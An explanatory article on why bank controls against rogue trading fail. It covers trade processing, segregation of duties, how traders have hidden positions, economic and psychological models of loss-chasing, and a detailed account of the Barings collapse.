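# Bank controls against rogue trading, and why they keep failing

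## How a trading desk works and how a position can be hidden

A rogue trader takes positions beyond his or her authority and conceals them from the employer. A position is what a trader or desk currently owns or owes, which produces a gain or loss when prices move. Banks let traders take positions worth many times what any of them could repay, and rely on internal controls to keep those positions visible and within agreed limits. Most of these controls are routine office work. Someone other than the trader records the trade, checks it with the other side, values it and asks about anything that does not fit. These controls have failed often and at great cost. In 1995 concealed losses in Singapore brought down Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. UBS lost $2.3 billion in 2011, three years after it reviewed its defences against unauthorised trading.

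The term "rogue trader" is open to dispute because it puts the blame on one person. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that the Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse in Britain, concluded that a number of people in the Barings group had failed to do their jobs properly.

### From order to reported profit

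Most well-known cases involve derivatives, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* defines as contracts that derive their value from an underlying asset, such as a commodity, a stock index or an interest rate. A future is a standardised, exchange-traded contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A forward is a similar contract whose terms two parties negotiate directly; CME Group's *Futures vs Forwards* briefly compares the two. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. The buyer pays for that right upfront, and the seller carries the risk from then on.

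Suppose a trader at a bank wants to buy 100 futures on a share index that stands at 5,000, and each contract gains or loses £10 for every point the index moves. The purchase would expose the bank to changes in the price of £5 million worth of shares (100 × 5,000 × £10).

Before sending the order, the trader should check that it fits within the desk's limits. Bank examiners look for this check under the Federal Reserve's *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998). The exchange then applies its own risk controls and matches the order with a seller's, as the futures trade association FIA teaches in *Lifecycle of a Futures Trade*. Once the orders match, a clearing house becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller. The Chicago Fed's *Clearing and Settlement of Exchange Traded Derivatives* (2009) explains that the two original parties rarely learn each other's identity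 and don't need to, because the clearing house guarantees performance to both. Legally, two new contracts with the clearing house replace the original one, a substitution that the Chicago Fed's *Understanding Derivatives* (2013) calls novation. Clearing houses deal only with their members, so a bank that is not a member has to go through a firm that is.

The trader then enters the trade in the bank's own systems. In 1998 this often meant a handwritten ticket carried to the back office, the staff who confirm, settle and record trades. With an automated system, the trader types the details into a screen and back-office staff verify them before final acceptance. Either way, the entry includes the date and time, the counterparty (the other party to the trade), the instrument, the amount, the price and the settlement date. Under the Federal Reserve's scheme, the trader has no further part in the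 processing, except to compare his or her daily positions with those the back office calculates separately.

The next step is confirmation, which means checking directly with the counterparty that a trade exists on the recorded terms. For a forward, back-office staff send the terms to the counterparty and wait for it to accept them. For a future, the clearing house already has a record of the matched trade, and staff compare that record, or a broker's statement, with the bank's. Comparing two records of the same trades, cash or positions is called reconciliation, and any item that differs between them is called a break.

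Meanwhile the bank has to deposit margin, which is cash or securities that a clearing house or broker demands as cover for open positions. The clearing house calculates the initial margin from the contract's past volatility and the number of open contracts, usually to cover one day's price movement with 95% to 99% confidence. According to the British tax authority HMRC's manual *Understanding corporate finance*, this protects the clearing house against price movements between the previous day's close and the time when it can close out a defaulter's position. At a rate of 5%, the bank in the example would deposit £250,000.

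At least once a day, the clearing house also revalues every open contract at the current market price, and members whose positions have lost value must pay the loss in cash, known as variation margin. If the index closes at 4,950, the bank pays 100 × 50 × £10, or £50,000, which goes to members on the winning side. According to the Chicago Fed, a settlement bank makes the payment on the member's behalf, and a refusal to pay would almost certainly count as a default. A loss on futures therefore costs the bank cash almost at once, whether or not anyone there has recognised the loss. A forward may require no cash until it matures, so a false one can go unexamined for much longer.

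The last step is to report the profit or loss. Traders keep a running estimate, but the Federal Reserve does not accept it as a basis for official figures. It asks banks to revalue positions using prices from sources independent of the trader, daily where trading is active and at least monthly in all cases. In many banks this is the job of product control, the finance staff who verify a desk's reported profit and loss independently of its traders. In the example, the £50,000 should appear in the desk's results, in the bank's cash payments and in the clearing house's statement. A trader who does not handle the payments or the statement can falsify only the results, and must then explain why they differ from the other two.

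### The offices and the three lines of defence

Banks group these tasks by office. The front office consists of traders, whose success the bank measures in profit, and sales staff, who bring in customers. The back office handles what happens after a trade. Many banks also have a middle office, which supports the desk and checks its risks and results daily. These terms are used loosely. In the Federal Reserve's manual, "back office" can mean one department or several, including financial control and risk management. The names matter less than the tasks a trader may not do, which include signing confirmations, reconciling records, clearing trades and controlling margin payments.

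The Federal Reserve expects back-office staff to work closely with the dealing room, giving it logistical support, and also to be the check that prevents unauthorised trading. These roles conflict, because a clerk who spends the day helping traders tidy up their entries is poorly placed to suspect them. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, found in its *Final Notice* (2012) that at UBS helping traders had largely taken priority over checking them.

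The offices fit into a broader scheme called the three lines of defence. At UBS, the first line was the front office's supervision of the desk, plus the Operations Division, which verified and settled trades. The second line was Finance (including product control), Risk and Compliance. The third was internal audit, which reported to the chairman of the board and the board's risk committee.

In *Operational risk* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, divides the work differently. The first line is business unit management, the second is an independent function for managing operational risk, and the third is independent assurance. The Committee's definition of a business unit broadly includes support functions such as Finance and Operations, so product control could belong to the first line there and to the second at UBS.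 The Committee allows such overlaps if the bank documents each line's duties and keeps the second line independent.

The three lines provide fewer than three separate chances to catch the same false trade, because people in the second line work largely from records that the first has already accepted, and auditors examine a desk only from time to time. If a junior clerk accepts a trader's explanation and clears a break, product control may never hear of it, as happened at UBS.

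### What counts as unauthorised trading

Supervisors need a definition because banks have to sort their losses by cause. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) lists "unauthorised activity" as a branch of internal fraud and gives three examples: transactions intentionally left unreported, transactions of an unauthorised type that lost money, and positions intentionally mismarked, meaning recorded at a false value. Embezzlement, forgery and other kinds of theft form a separate branch.

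The European Commission has since classified rogue trading differently. Its operational risk rules, in force since 23 September 2026 according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), put it in the same category as the theft or manipulation of data, and mention the manipulation of positions, risks and profit and loss accounts as ways of doing it. The 2003 definition of internal fraud includes acts meant to circumvent company policy, whereas the Commission's refers to acts "intended to defraud and misappropriate property". That wording does not easily describe a trader who hoped to make money for the bank, even though the rules expressly name rogue trading.

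Unlike a thief, who takes the money, a rogue trader usually loses it to other people in the market. Any gain to the trader comes through a bonus, a reputation or keeping a job a little longer.

A rogue trader exceeds their authority and hides it. A loss alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. If the trader in the example had authority to buy 100 contracts and recorded them correctly, and the index then halved, the bank would simply have made a bad bet, however large the loss. A trader may also exceed a limit openly, in which case the excess appears in that night's reports and a manager can deal with it.

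Deliberate mispricing is harder to identify because it can look exactly like an honest mistake. Many instruments have no quoted price, so staff value them with a model, which may be wrong. The European Commission classifies losses from errors in a model's design, formulae or assumptions separately from fraud. But a trader who knowingly enters a flattering price has mismarked the position. The distinction depends on what the trader knew, and investigators may have little evidence of that beyond messages and the pattern of past errors.

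### Hiding a real position behind a false one

In the example of the 100 futures, suppose the trader's limit is 20. To hide the excess, the trader enters a sale of 100 of the same contracts at the same price in the bank's systems. This is a fictitious trade, meaning that no counterparty has agreed to it. The index then falls from 5,000 to 4,950.

| | Real purchase | Fictitious sale | Total in the bank's records |
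|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Profit or loss | −£50,000 | +£50,000 | £0 |
| Variation margin to pay | £50,000 | none | £50,000 |

On paper the desk is hedged, because any loss on one trade is matched by a gain on the other. The net position, which subtracts sales from purchases, is zero, so it does not breach a limit on net positions. The gross position, which adds the two together, is 200 contracts, so a manager who looked at gross figures would see an unusually busy desk. The bank has actually bought 100 contracts, sold none and lost £50,000. If the index had risen, the false sale would have hidden a profit instead, and the trader could have revealed it later by altering or cancelling the false entry.

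The bottom row of the table shows the scheme's weakest point. The clearing house has a record of the purchase but not the sale, so the bank pays out £50,000 on a desk that reports no loss. The first proper reconciliation would reveal a sale that nobody outside the bank knows about.

For that reason, a trader will look for a kind of false trade that outsiders check late or not at all. The FSA lists several such methods at UBS. The front-office system accepted futures booked to a counterparty named only as "internal" and did not require a matching entry elsewhere in the bank. False trades in exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like ordinary shares) had deferred settlement dates. A trader could also manipulate the reported profit and loss by entering genuine futures trades late, without inventing any.

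A trader with a dishonest partner outside the bank can hide a loss without inventing a trade. One method is adjusted-price trading, which the Federal Reserve calls unacceptable. For example, a bank holds a bond that it bought at 100 and that is now worth 90. The dealer who sold the bond buys it back at 100, and in return the bank pays the dealer 60 for another bond worth 50. The bank's accounts show no loss, but it now holds a bond overvalued by 10. Both trades are real and the dealer will confirm them, so a confirmation check would miss the scheme, and only an independent check of the prices would expose it.

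### The main cases

For two of the eight cases in the table, the size of the loss and the length of concealment come from official sources: the Reserve Bank of Australia for Barings and the FSA for UBS. The other entries use round numbers from widely published accounts.

| Firm | Trader | Discovered | Loss | Concealed for | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidder Peabody | Joseph Jett, who denied hiding anything | 1994 | About $350m in false profits | Over 2 years | Internal review of the desk's forward trades |
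| Barings | Nick Leeson | 1995 | £927m, including the cost of closing positions | 2½ years | Staff examined the Singapore accounts as Leeson fled |
| Daiwa | Toshihide Iguchi | 1995 | $1.1bn | About 11 years | Iguchi confessed by letter |
| Sumitomo | Yasuo Hamanaka | 1996 | $2.6bn | About 10 years | Regulators' questions and an internal inquiry, then a confession |
| Allfirst | John Rusnak | 2002 | $691m | About 5 years | Staff found trades without confirmations |
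| National Australia Bank | Four currency options traders | 2004 | A$360m | Over 2 years, with most of the loss in the last months | Junior colleagues reported it |
| Société Générale | Jérôme Kerviel | 2008 | €4.9bn | About 2½ years | A named counterparty denied a trade |
| UBS | Kweku Adoboli | 2011 | $2.3bn | 2¾ years | Questions from finance staff, then a confession |

The losses are not directly comparable. Kidder Peabody's figure is for profits the firm reported but never earned, rather than cash lost in the market, and Sumitomo was a trading company dealing in copper, not a bank. The list also overrepresents hidden positions that ended badly, because a trader who hid a position, won the money back and deleted the false entries would leave no loss to classify. Nobody knows how many traders have done this.

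## Judging the threat: why a concealed loss grows

A rogue trader usually loses money in the market rather than stealing it, so a bank can't catch one by watching for payments to the wrong people. The trader needs time, because the false entries hiding the loss have to stay in place until it is recovered. Someone who inflates a result to earn a bonus ends up in much the same position, having recorded a profit that will never arrive as cash.

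Ordinary trading rarely recovers a hidden loss. The trader in the earlier example has a limit of 20 index futures and a hidden loss of £50,000. At £10 a point for each contract, 20 contracts earn £200 a point, so the index would have to rise 250 points, or 5%, to recover the money. With 100 contracts, a rise of 50 points would be enough. The bank also expects the desk to report its usual profit, so a trader who used that profit to cover the loss would have to explain a poor year. To recover the money quickly, the trader therefore needs a larger unauthorised position, which can also lose more.

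Institutional Investor's *How to be a rogue trader* quotes the journalist John Gapper as saying that notorious rogue traders carry on until someone catches them or the loss becomes disastrous. Gapper finds this their most mysterious shared flaw, but traders who won the money back and stopped never became notorious.

### Gambling for resurrection

The trader's incentives explain much of this behaviour. Gambling for resurrection means taking large risks after a loss because success would erase the loss and failure would leave the gambler little worse off. A trader with a hidden loss of £1 million may already expect dismissal, disgrace and perhaps prosecution. The trader can't repay that sum or a loss of £100 million, so the bank bears the extra loss.

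Let C be the trader's penalty for confessing now, D the penalty if a bigger loss is discovered later, and p the chance of winning the money back in time. A trader who compares only the average penalties will gamble if (1 − p) × D is less than C. When C and D are equal, any chance of recovery makes even a bad bet look better than confession. In practice D is probably larger, because courts and employers consider the size of a loss. But with an even chance of recovery, D would have to be more than twice C before confession became the better choice.

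This explanation requires no special psychology. It also implies that harsher punishment for everyone, including those who own up early, may achieve little, because it raises C along with D. A wide gap between C and D, or a low p, discourages the gamble.

### Doubling the stake

Suppose a trader hides a loss of £1 million, then makes a bet with equal chances of winning or losing £1 million. If the bet succeeds, the trader has recovered the loss and stops. Otherwise the hidden loss doubles to £2 million, and the trader bets the new total in the next round.

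| Rounds lost in a row | Chance of this happening | Hidden deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | £2 million |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | £4 million |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | £32 million |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | £1,024 million |

If 1,024 traders did this, each for up to ten rounds, on average 1,023 would clear the deficit and one would leave a loss of £1,024 million. Most would finish quickly, and the average would be about two rounds. In every row, the chance multiplied by the deficit is £1 million, the trader's original loss, so the betting leaves the bank's average loss unchanged but concentrates it in one very rare case.

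So most concealments of this kind would end undetected. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, some safer than others. The odds don't have to be exactly fair. If the trader wins only 45% of the time, the chance of ten straight losses rises to about 1 in 395, so nearly all traders would still go undetected, although the bank's average loss grows to about £2.6 million.

The trader must also be able to place the bets. The tenth stake is £512 million, and a trader would need a position of about £51 billion to gain or lose that much on a 1% move in a share index. With initial margin at 5%, the bank would have to deposit over £2.5 billion, and somebody would have to approve the payment. Few traders could reach a stake of that size with futures alone.

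The assumption that traders stop once they have recovered their losses is even weaker. According to *Rogue traders* (Dong, Guasoni and Mayerhofer, 2023), Nick Leeson at Barings at first recovered hidden losses and even showed a profit, then went on to lose far more. A trader who has won back hidden losses without being noticed has less reason to confess the next time.

Finally, the example leaves out the controls. Suppose that after every lost round a check has a 50% chance of exposing the deficit. Two thirds of the traders would still get away with it, because half of them win the first bet before any check takes place. But the chance of losing ten rounds and escaping all ten checks falls to about 1 in a million. With fair bets the bank's average loss remains £1 million, but it is now spread over many small losses instead of one ruinous one. Controls that miss most offenders could therefore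 still protect a bank quite well from collapse, provided that the checks are frequent and each has a separate chance of success. Ten checks by a clerk who accepts the same explanation every time give little more protection than one.

### Escalation of commitment

One possible explanation from psychology is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action when one is personally responsible for it. Barry Staw made the idea famous with a 1976 experiment in which participants played a finance executive. Some chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, while others read that somebody else had made the choice. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Participants gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

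Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have produced differing results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, half again as many people as in the original sample. They found no escalation, as participants put more money into whichever product looked more promising. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the people who had made the first decision to justify it briefly, which could matter if escalation comes from a wish to defend one's choices. The replication register in FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page named after Staw's paper, also lists a 2022 test with a mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers registered their plan in advance, reports partial support.

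*A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* reports an older experiment in which people invested in a stock that eventually did nothing but lose. Those who had earlier experienced an irregular mix of gains and losses kept raising their investment, while those who had experienced a regular pattern or an unbroken run of gains did not. The result fits trading rather well, because a trader's experience is nearly always irregular and past losing runs have usually ended.

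If personal responsibility is the problem, a bank could hand a losing position to someone who did not open it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this remedy in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*). But a bank can only reassign a position it knows about, so this can help only before the trader hides the loss.

### Paper losses and realised losses

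Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a separate explanation for loss-chasing, or taking more risk to win back a loss. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the amount they started with. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of equal size, but each further pound lost hurts less than the one before.

Suppose a trader values a gain of £x million at √x and a loss of £x million at −2√x. A trader who is £1 million down and still measures from the original starting point values that position at −2. A bet with an even chance of winning or losing £1 million would leave the trader either at zero or £2 million down, which is valued at about −2.8. The average is −1.4, which is better than −2, so the trader takes the bet. If the trader instead accepts the loss and measures from the new, lower level, the same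 bet offers +1 or −2. The average is −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from not betting, so the trader turns it down.

Whether someone has accepted a loss should therefore change what they do next, and *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) found that it does. People took less risk after a realised loss, when money had changed hands, and more after a paper loss. Participants bet on four throws of a die, with a one-in-six chance each time of winning seven times their stake. After the third throw, some had to settle up in cash while the rest played on. Among those who had lost all three times, people with paper losses then raised their stakes by 23 cents on average, while those who had settled up cut theirs by 15 cents.

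*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) reports the same experiment with 203 people from a university pool in Mannheim, who each had €8 and could bet up to €2 a throw. The gap after losses was 16 cents, which was in the expected direction but could have been chance (p = 0.12). About three quarters of it came from people who had settled their losses and then bet less. Those with paper losses raised their stakes by only 4 cents, so they hardly chased their losses. The effect was clearer after gains, at 22 cents, which may be relevant to traders who hide a profit and keep betting with it.

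The same team then tried bets with even chances, and bets with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Across 304 participants they found no significant difference between paper and realised outcomes. The doubling example uses even chances, so on this evidence ordinary people would not chase losses in that setting. A possible reason for the difference is that stakes were capped at €2, so an even bet often could not bring a participant back to zero, whereas the trader in the example sets the stake so that one win always does.

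It is doubtful how far these findings apply to a trading floor. Staw's participants allocated imaginary money. The students in Mannheim risked a few euros of their own, could not hide their losses, and knew that the game would end after four rounds. A rogue trader risks the bank's money and faces dismissal if discovered. A hidden loss may not even count as a paper loss, because with futures the bank pays the cash within a day, although the trader's own results and bonus remain untouched. Field studies of professional futures traders do not settle the matter because, as Merkle and colleagues report, their results conflict. Coval and Shumway (2005) found that traders who had gained in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, but Frino, Grant and Johnstone (2008) found the opposite in a similar setting.

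Elise Payzan-Le Nestour, an economist interviewed in UNSW BusinessThink's *Can high levels of volatility make traders go rogue?*, argues that rogue traders misperceive risk rather than seek it, because long exposure to volatile markets dulls their sense of how dangerous a position is. If she is right, changes in pay or punishment would have little effect on them. The psychological evidence is suggestive at best. The payoff argument is stronger, because it requires only that failure leaves the trader little worse off than confession would.

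### A model of rational fraud

Kimberly Krawiec's *Accounting for Greed* examines why rogue trading persists despite the many laws and internal rules meant to stop it. Dong and colleagues explain it with a mathematical model in which traders cheat because they profit from it, even when they have no earlier loss to hide. The model fits traders who inflate their results better than those who chase losses.

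In the model, a fraud is a small, forbidden bet on the capital of the whole firm. With a small probability ε the firm goes bankrupt. Otherwise its capital grows by a fraction 1/(1 − ε) − 1, which is roughly ε, and the trader passes the gain off as skill. On average the firm gains nothing. Suppose the firm has £1,000 million and ε is 0.1%. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the trader can report an extra £1 million. A trader who manages £10 million of the firm's capital and one who manages £500 million both lose everything if the firm fails, but the extra £1 million seems like a 10% return for the first and a barely visible 0.2% for the second.

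This gives small traders a stronger temptation to cheat. In the model, a number γ between 0 and 1 measures a trader's dislike of risk, with 0 meaning indifference. For one small bet, cheating benefits any trader whose share of the firm's capital is below 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.5 it benefits anyone with less than half. In the full model, two traders act continuously and can put off cheating, which lowers the threshold. With the paper's standard values, it is about 43% for a trader whose colleague is honest, and lower if both can cheat. A trader whose share falls below the threshold cheats just enough to bring it back up, and otherwise stays honest. A trader who manages all the capital never cheats, because the gains and losses then fall on the same person.

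Dong and colleagues find that fraud can arise even when bonuses don't reward gains while ignoring losses. They assume that each trader receives a fixed share of his or her own profits and losses, much like a bonus that the bank can claw back. The trader still has a motive for fraud because he or she keeps the credit for the gain but shares the cost of bankruptcy with others. Within the model, basing pay on the whole firm's result would remove this motive, but it would also weaken the reward for trading well.

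The main finding for monitoring is that nobody can detect the fraud by watching a trader's wealth, however closely, because the fraud adds steady gains and no extra volatility until the day the firm fails. In simulations with the standard values, about 95% of firms survived until the traders' contracts ended, after three years on average. More skilled traders cheated less in total. With longer horizons, traders cheated less at any given moment, but total fraud still rose, steeply for horizons up to about five years.

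The model has no back office, so it shows only that profit figures are a poor detector. A clerk who asked the counterparty whether a trade existed could still find the fraud. The threshold also cannot be applied directly to a real bank. If a thousand traders each managed a tiny share of the capital, nearly all would fall below a threshold anywhere near 43%, and the model would predict that they cheat. Conscience, fear of prison and the controls themselves presumably explain much of why fewer real traders do. The model also assumes that a trader loses everything in a bankruptcy, so fraud vanishes once γ reaches 1 because nobody would then take that risk. A real trader whose bank fails usually keeps a house and some savings, so fraud may tempt people who would be too cautious to commit it in the model.

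*Curbing rogue behaviour*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, gives a similar warning about limits. It models a rogue trader as someone who maximises the expected personal benefit from a position's profit or loss, and finds that limits on value at risk (VaR) are not enough to restrain such a person. VaR is an estimate of the loss that a position should exceed only on a stated small share of days. The doubling example shows one reason a VaR limit may not be enough. Taken as a single bet, the ten-round plan fails less than 0.1% of the time, so a measure that ignores the worst 1% of outcomes would put the risk at zero.

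### What loss records can show

Banks keep databases of operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses at 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion. The largest 20 losses made up €17.6 billion, or 29.5%, of that. Errors in processing transactions were the most common kind of loss, followed by fraud by outsiders. The costliest kind was improper dealings with clients and faulty products or business practices. Internal fraud, the category that includes unauthorised trading, was neither the most common nor the costliest.

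In the same exercise, the typical bank estimated that it would suffer a loss above €194 million once in 1,000 years. Société Générale's loss in January 2008 was about 25 times that. The comparison is rough because Société Générale was far larger than the typical participant, but it suggests that a bank's ordinary losses offer little guidance about extreme ones.

More recent figures come from ORX, an association through which financial firms pool their loss data. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on a database of 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in gross losses. It reports that total losses among 79 banks were at a five-year low in 2025. Losses had also fallen the year before, according to ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The public summary has no separate figure for unauthorised trading, and a low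 total is a poor guide to it. The average event in the database cost about €520,000, so one loss the size of Société Générale's equals more than 9,000 average ones. Several years of low totals may only mean that no such loss has surfaced.

Firms are more worried about internal fraud than the totals would suggest. In ORX's *Top Risk Review H2 shows fraud risks surging across the financial sector* (2025), firms rated it among the fastest-growing risks. Part of that concern is about criminals who recruit bank employees, which has little to do with hidden trading positions.

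These databases all leave out successful concealments. In the doubling example, a loss database would contain one event of £1,024 million and no trace of the other 1,023 traders. An estimate of the number of offenders based on it would be about 1,000 times too low, and the typical case would seem enormous, although most deficits never went above a few million pounds. The total amount lost would still be right, because the other traders won their money back. Real records are messier, since some traders win and then start again, and banks may deal with small cases quietly or record them as ordinary market losses. Still, loss data are probably a better guide to what unauthorised trading costs than to how often it happens, and a bank that has never recorded a case can't conclude that its traders have never hidden anything.

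## Separating trading from record-keeping

The fictitious sale in the earlier example hides 100 index futures only until someone independent of the trader compares the bank's records with the clearing house's. Banks therefore start with segregation of duties, the basic rule that no one who trades may confirm, settle, record or value the same trades. This separation helps even if clerks are no more honest than traders, because a trader who cannot change the records has to deceive or recruit someone who can, and keep doing so for as long as the position stays hidden. A rule from the PRA, Britain's bank supervisor, makes a firm's senior staff responsible for defining the separation.

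### What separation requires in practice

Giving traders and back-office staff separate job titles achieves little if the same manager decides both groups' bonuses. The head of the back office should report to someone outside trading, and that person should decide back-office pay and promotions. The two reporting lines eventually meet, if only at the chief executive. The higher they meet, the harder it is for a trader's manager to overrule a clerk.

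Computer permissions should follow the same division. A trader needs to enter trades, but not to approve them, alter them after the back office has accepted them, open accounts or choose which accounts appear in reports. An employee who moves from the back office to a trading desk should lose the old permissions on the same day.

Control of cash is especially important for futures, because a losing position requires margin payments. The person who releases a payment should have no part in trading, and should first check the request against a statement sent directly by the clearing house or broker. If the statement comes through the trader, the trader may have altered it.

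The bank also has to plan for absences. When a settlement clerk is ill, another back-office employee should take over, because a trader who fills in even for a day can clear away items that would raise questions. When the trader is away, a colleague should be able to explain the desk's positions from the records. This is hardest in small and remote offices. An office of four people may have only one who understands settlement, so head office must do part of the work.

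### One manager for both offices at Barings

The main official account of the Barings collapse is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented its findings to Parliament in a statement printed in Hansard (1995). *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study, reprints many of the report's figures.

Nick Leeson went to Singapore in March 1992 as a settlement officer, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. He became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary that dealt on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX), and kept control of its back office, with the final say on payments, confirmations, reconciliations, accounting entries and position reports. James Bax, who ran the region, already feared that the new structure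 would prove disastrous, according to a memo of 25 March 1992 quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995).

Leeson had authority to carry out clients' orders and to profit from price differences between exchanges, a form of arbitrage that Barings called switching. Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices. A trader who bought futures where the price was lower and at the same moment sold the same amount in the other city would earn the difference, whichever way the index moved.

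Leeson hid his other trading in account 88888, which dated from July 1992. The subsidiary recorded it as an error account, a kind of suspense account that holds items until someone establishes where they belong, while SIMEX recorded it as a client account of Barings in London. London did not see it in the daily reports because Leeson had asked a systems consultant to leave it out. *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995), which drew on a confidential document prepared for the failed bank's administrators, reports that Leeson told staff to shred one copy of the account's statement and give him the other. At each month end, accounting entries reduced the account's large debt to an amount that genuine errors might leave. Matching entries showed the difference as money due from somebody else, and staff later reversed both sets of entries.

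Separation alone would very probably have exposed the account. An independent back-office manager would have had no reason to shred the statements, and would eventually have asked London about an account that the exchange listed as belonging to London.

Leeson also needed the arbitrage to look profitable. SIMEX let a member firm act as both buyer and seller in a trade if it had first offered the price openly on the floor. Leeson made such trades between account 88888 and the arbitrage accounts, then had settlements staff change the recorded prices. On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from an arbitrage account at an average price of 18,950, but the subsidiary's settlement system showed an average of 19,019. At ¥500 a point per contract, the extra 69 points moved about ¥240 million of profit into the arbitrage account and left an equal loss in 88888.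 Changes on four days that month moved a net ¥2,245 million, or roughly £14 million.

Staff split each trade into several entries, so that the deals seemed to have taken place at different times of day. An independent clerk would have had access to the exchange's price and no reason to enter a different one.

### Reported and actual positions

*Not Just One Man* gives these figures for the end of February 1995, with all contracts converted to Singapore sizes:

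| Contract | Reported to Barings | Unauthorised position in account 88888 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 futures | 30,112 bought, supposedly matched by equal sales | 61,039 bought |
| Japanese government bond futures | 15,940 sold, supposedly matched by equal purchases | 28,034 sold |
| Euroyen (short-term interest rate) futures | 601 sold, supposedly matched by equal purchases | 6,845 sold |
| Nikkei 225 options | None | 70,892 sold |

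Leeson had bought in both Osaka and Singapore, but Barings believed he was running an arbitrage in which sales in Singapore cancelled out the purchases in Osaka. A separate back office in Singapore would have found account 88888, but the Singapore exchange's statements would not have shown it the Osaka positions, so someone still had to combine the positions on the two exchanges. The Osaka exchange published its members' positions weekly, so rivals could see how much Barings had bought there, and many assumed that it had a matching position elsewhere.

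Leeson sold most of the options in pairs called straddles, each combining an option to buy and an option to sell at the same set price. The seller keeps both upfront payments if the index ends near that price, and loses heavily if it moves far in either direction. Most of his set prices were between 18,500 and 20,000. The index stood at 19,350 when an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, and had dropped to 17,950 by 23 January. Account 88888 held no net position in Nikkei futures before the earthquake, but Leeson bought 10,814 contracts on 20 January and held over 60,000 by 22 February, much as the theory of gambling for resurrection would predict.

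The exchange's statements listed the options, so an independent clerk would have seen them. The clerk might not have objected, though. Leeson had no authority to sell any options, but the clerk would have needed a list of what each trader was allowed to trade to know that.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8m | £21m | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | £185m | £208m |
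| 1995, to the collapse | £18.6m | £619m | £827m |

The total includes about £2 million lost in 1992. Closing the positions after the collapse added £100 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a quarter of the eventual loss arose on a single day, so the date the two jobs were separated mattered a great deal.

### The money from London

The London office is a harder test of the rule. The people there who sent the money did not work for Leeson, but that separation did not stop him.

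Leeson's positions needed margin. Barings often paid margin for clients who could not send money in time, and meant to recover it quickly. London managers generally believed they were funding such loans. By the end, Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and its credit committee had never formally reviewed the lending. Its London and Tokyo offices had advanced $354 million to Singapore by the end of 1994 and sent another $835 million in the next two months.

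From November 1994, Singapore usually asked for margin in a round sum of dollars, half for clients' positions and half for the bank's own. Genuine positions would almost never need such an even split day after day. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, had noticed the split but put it down to poor bookkeeping. Brenda Granger, who managed futures and options settlements, recalled that staff joked about sending somebody's mother out to run the department. In February 1995, Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, discovered that a clerk in Singapore knew the total for the day and made up the parts to fit.

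Gleeson reports that the amount London could not reconcile grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995. The 1993 figure is very close to Leeson's hidden loss at the time, £23 million. The match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that anyone who had traced this one discrepancy to its source would have found most of the problem while it was still small.

Staff in London could have recalculated the margin with SPAN, the system SIMEX used, and seen that Leeson was asking for too much. They also had data on account 88888, which he had removed from the ordinary reports but not from the daily margin file. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, an article on Risk.net, confirms that the London securities company received margin details of all the Singapore trades every day. London's staff were independent enough to refuse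 a payment, but no procedure required them to match his requests to these figures before paying.

### The audit warning and the late split

Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office in the summer of 1994. Their August report described Leeson's double role as "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back-office team, signing cheques, and signing off the SIMEX and bank reconciliations.

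Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would give up the four duties at once. Leeson kept all of them, and no senior manager in London checked. The auditors had also weakened their warning. The Independent reports that the same 24-page document advised keeping Leeson as long as possible to maintain profits, a view his managers shared.

If Barings had acted on the advice in August, a new signatory would have had to reconcile account 88888 with the exchange's statement. The hidden loss at that point was probably between £23 million, its size the previous December, and £208 million, its size the following December. Barings had about £350 million of capital and could have survived a loss of either size.

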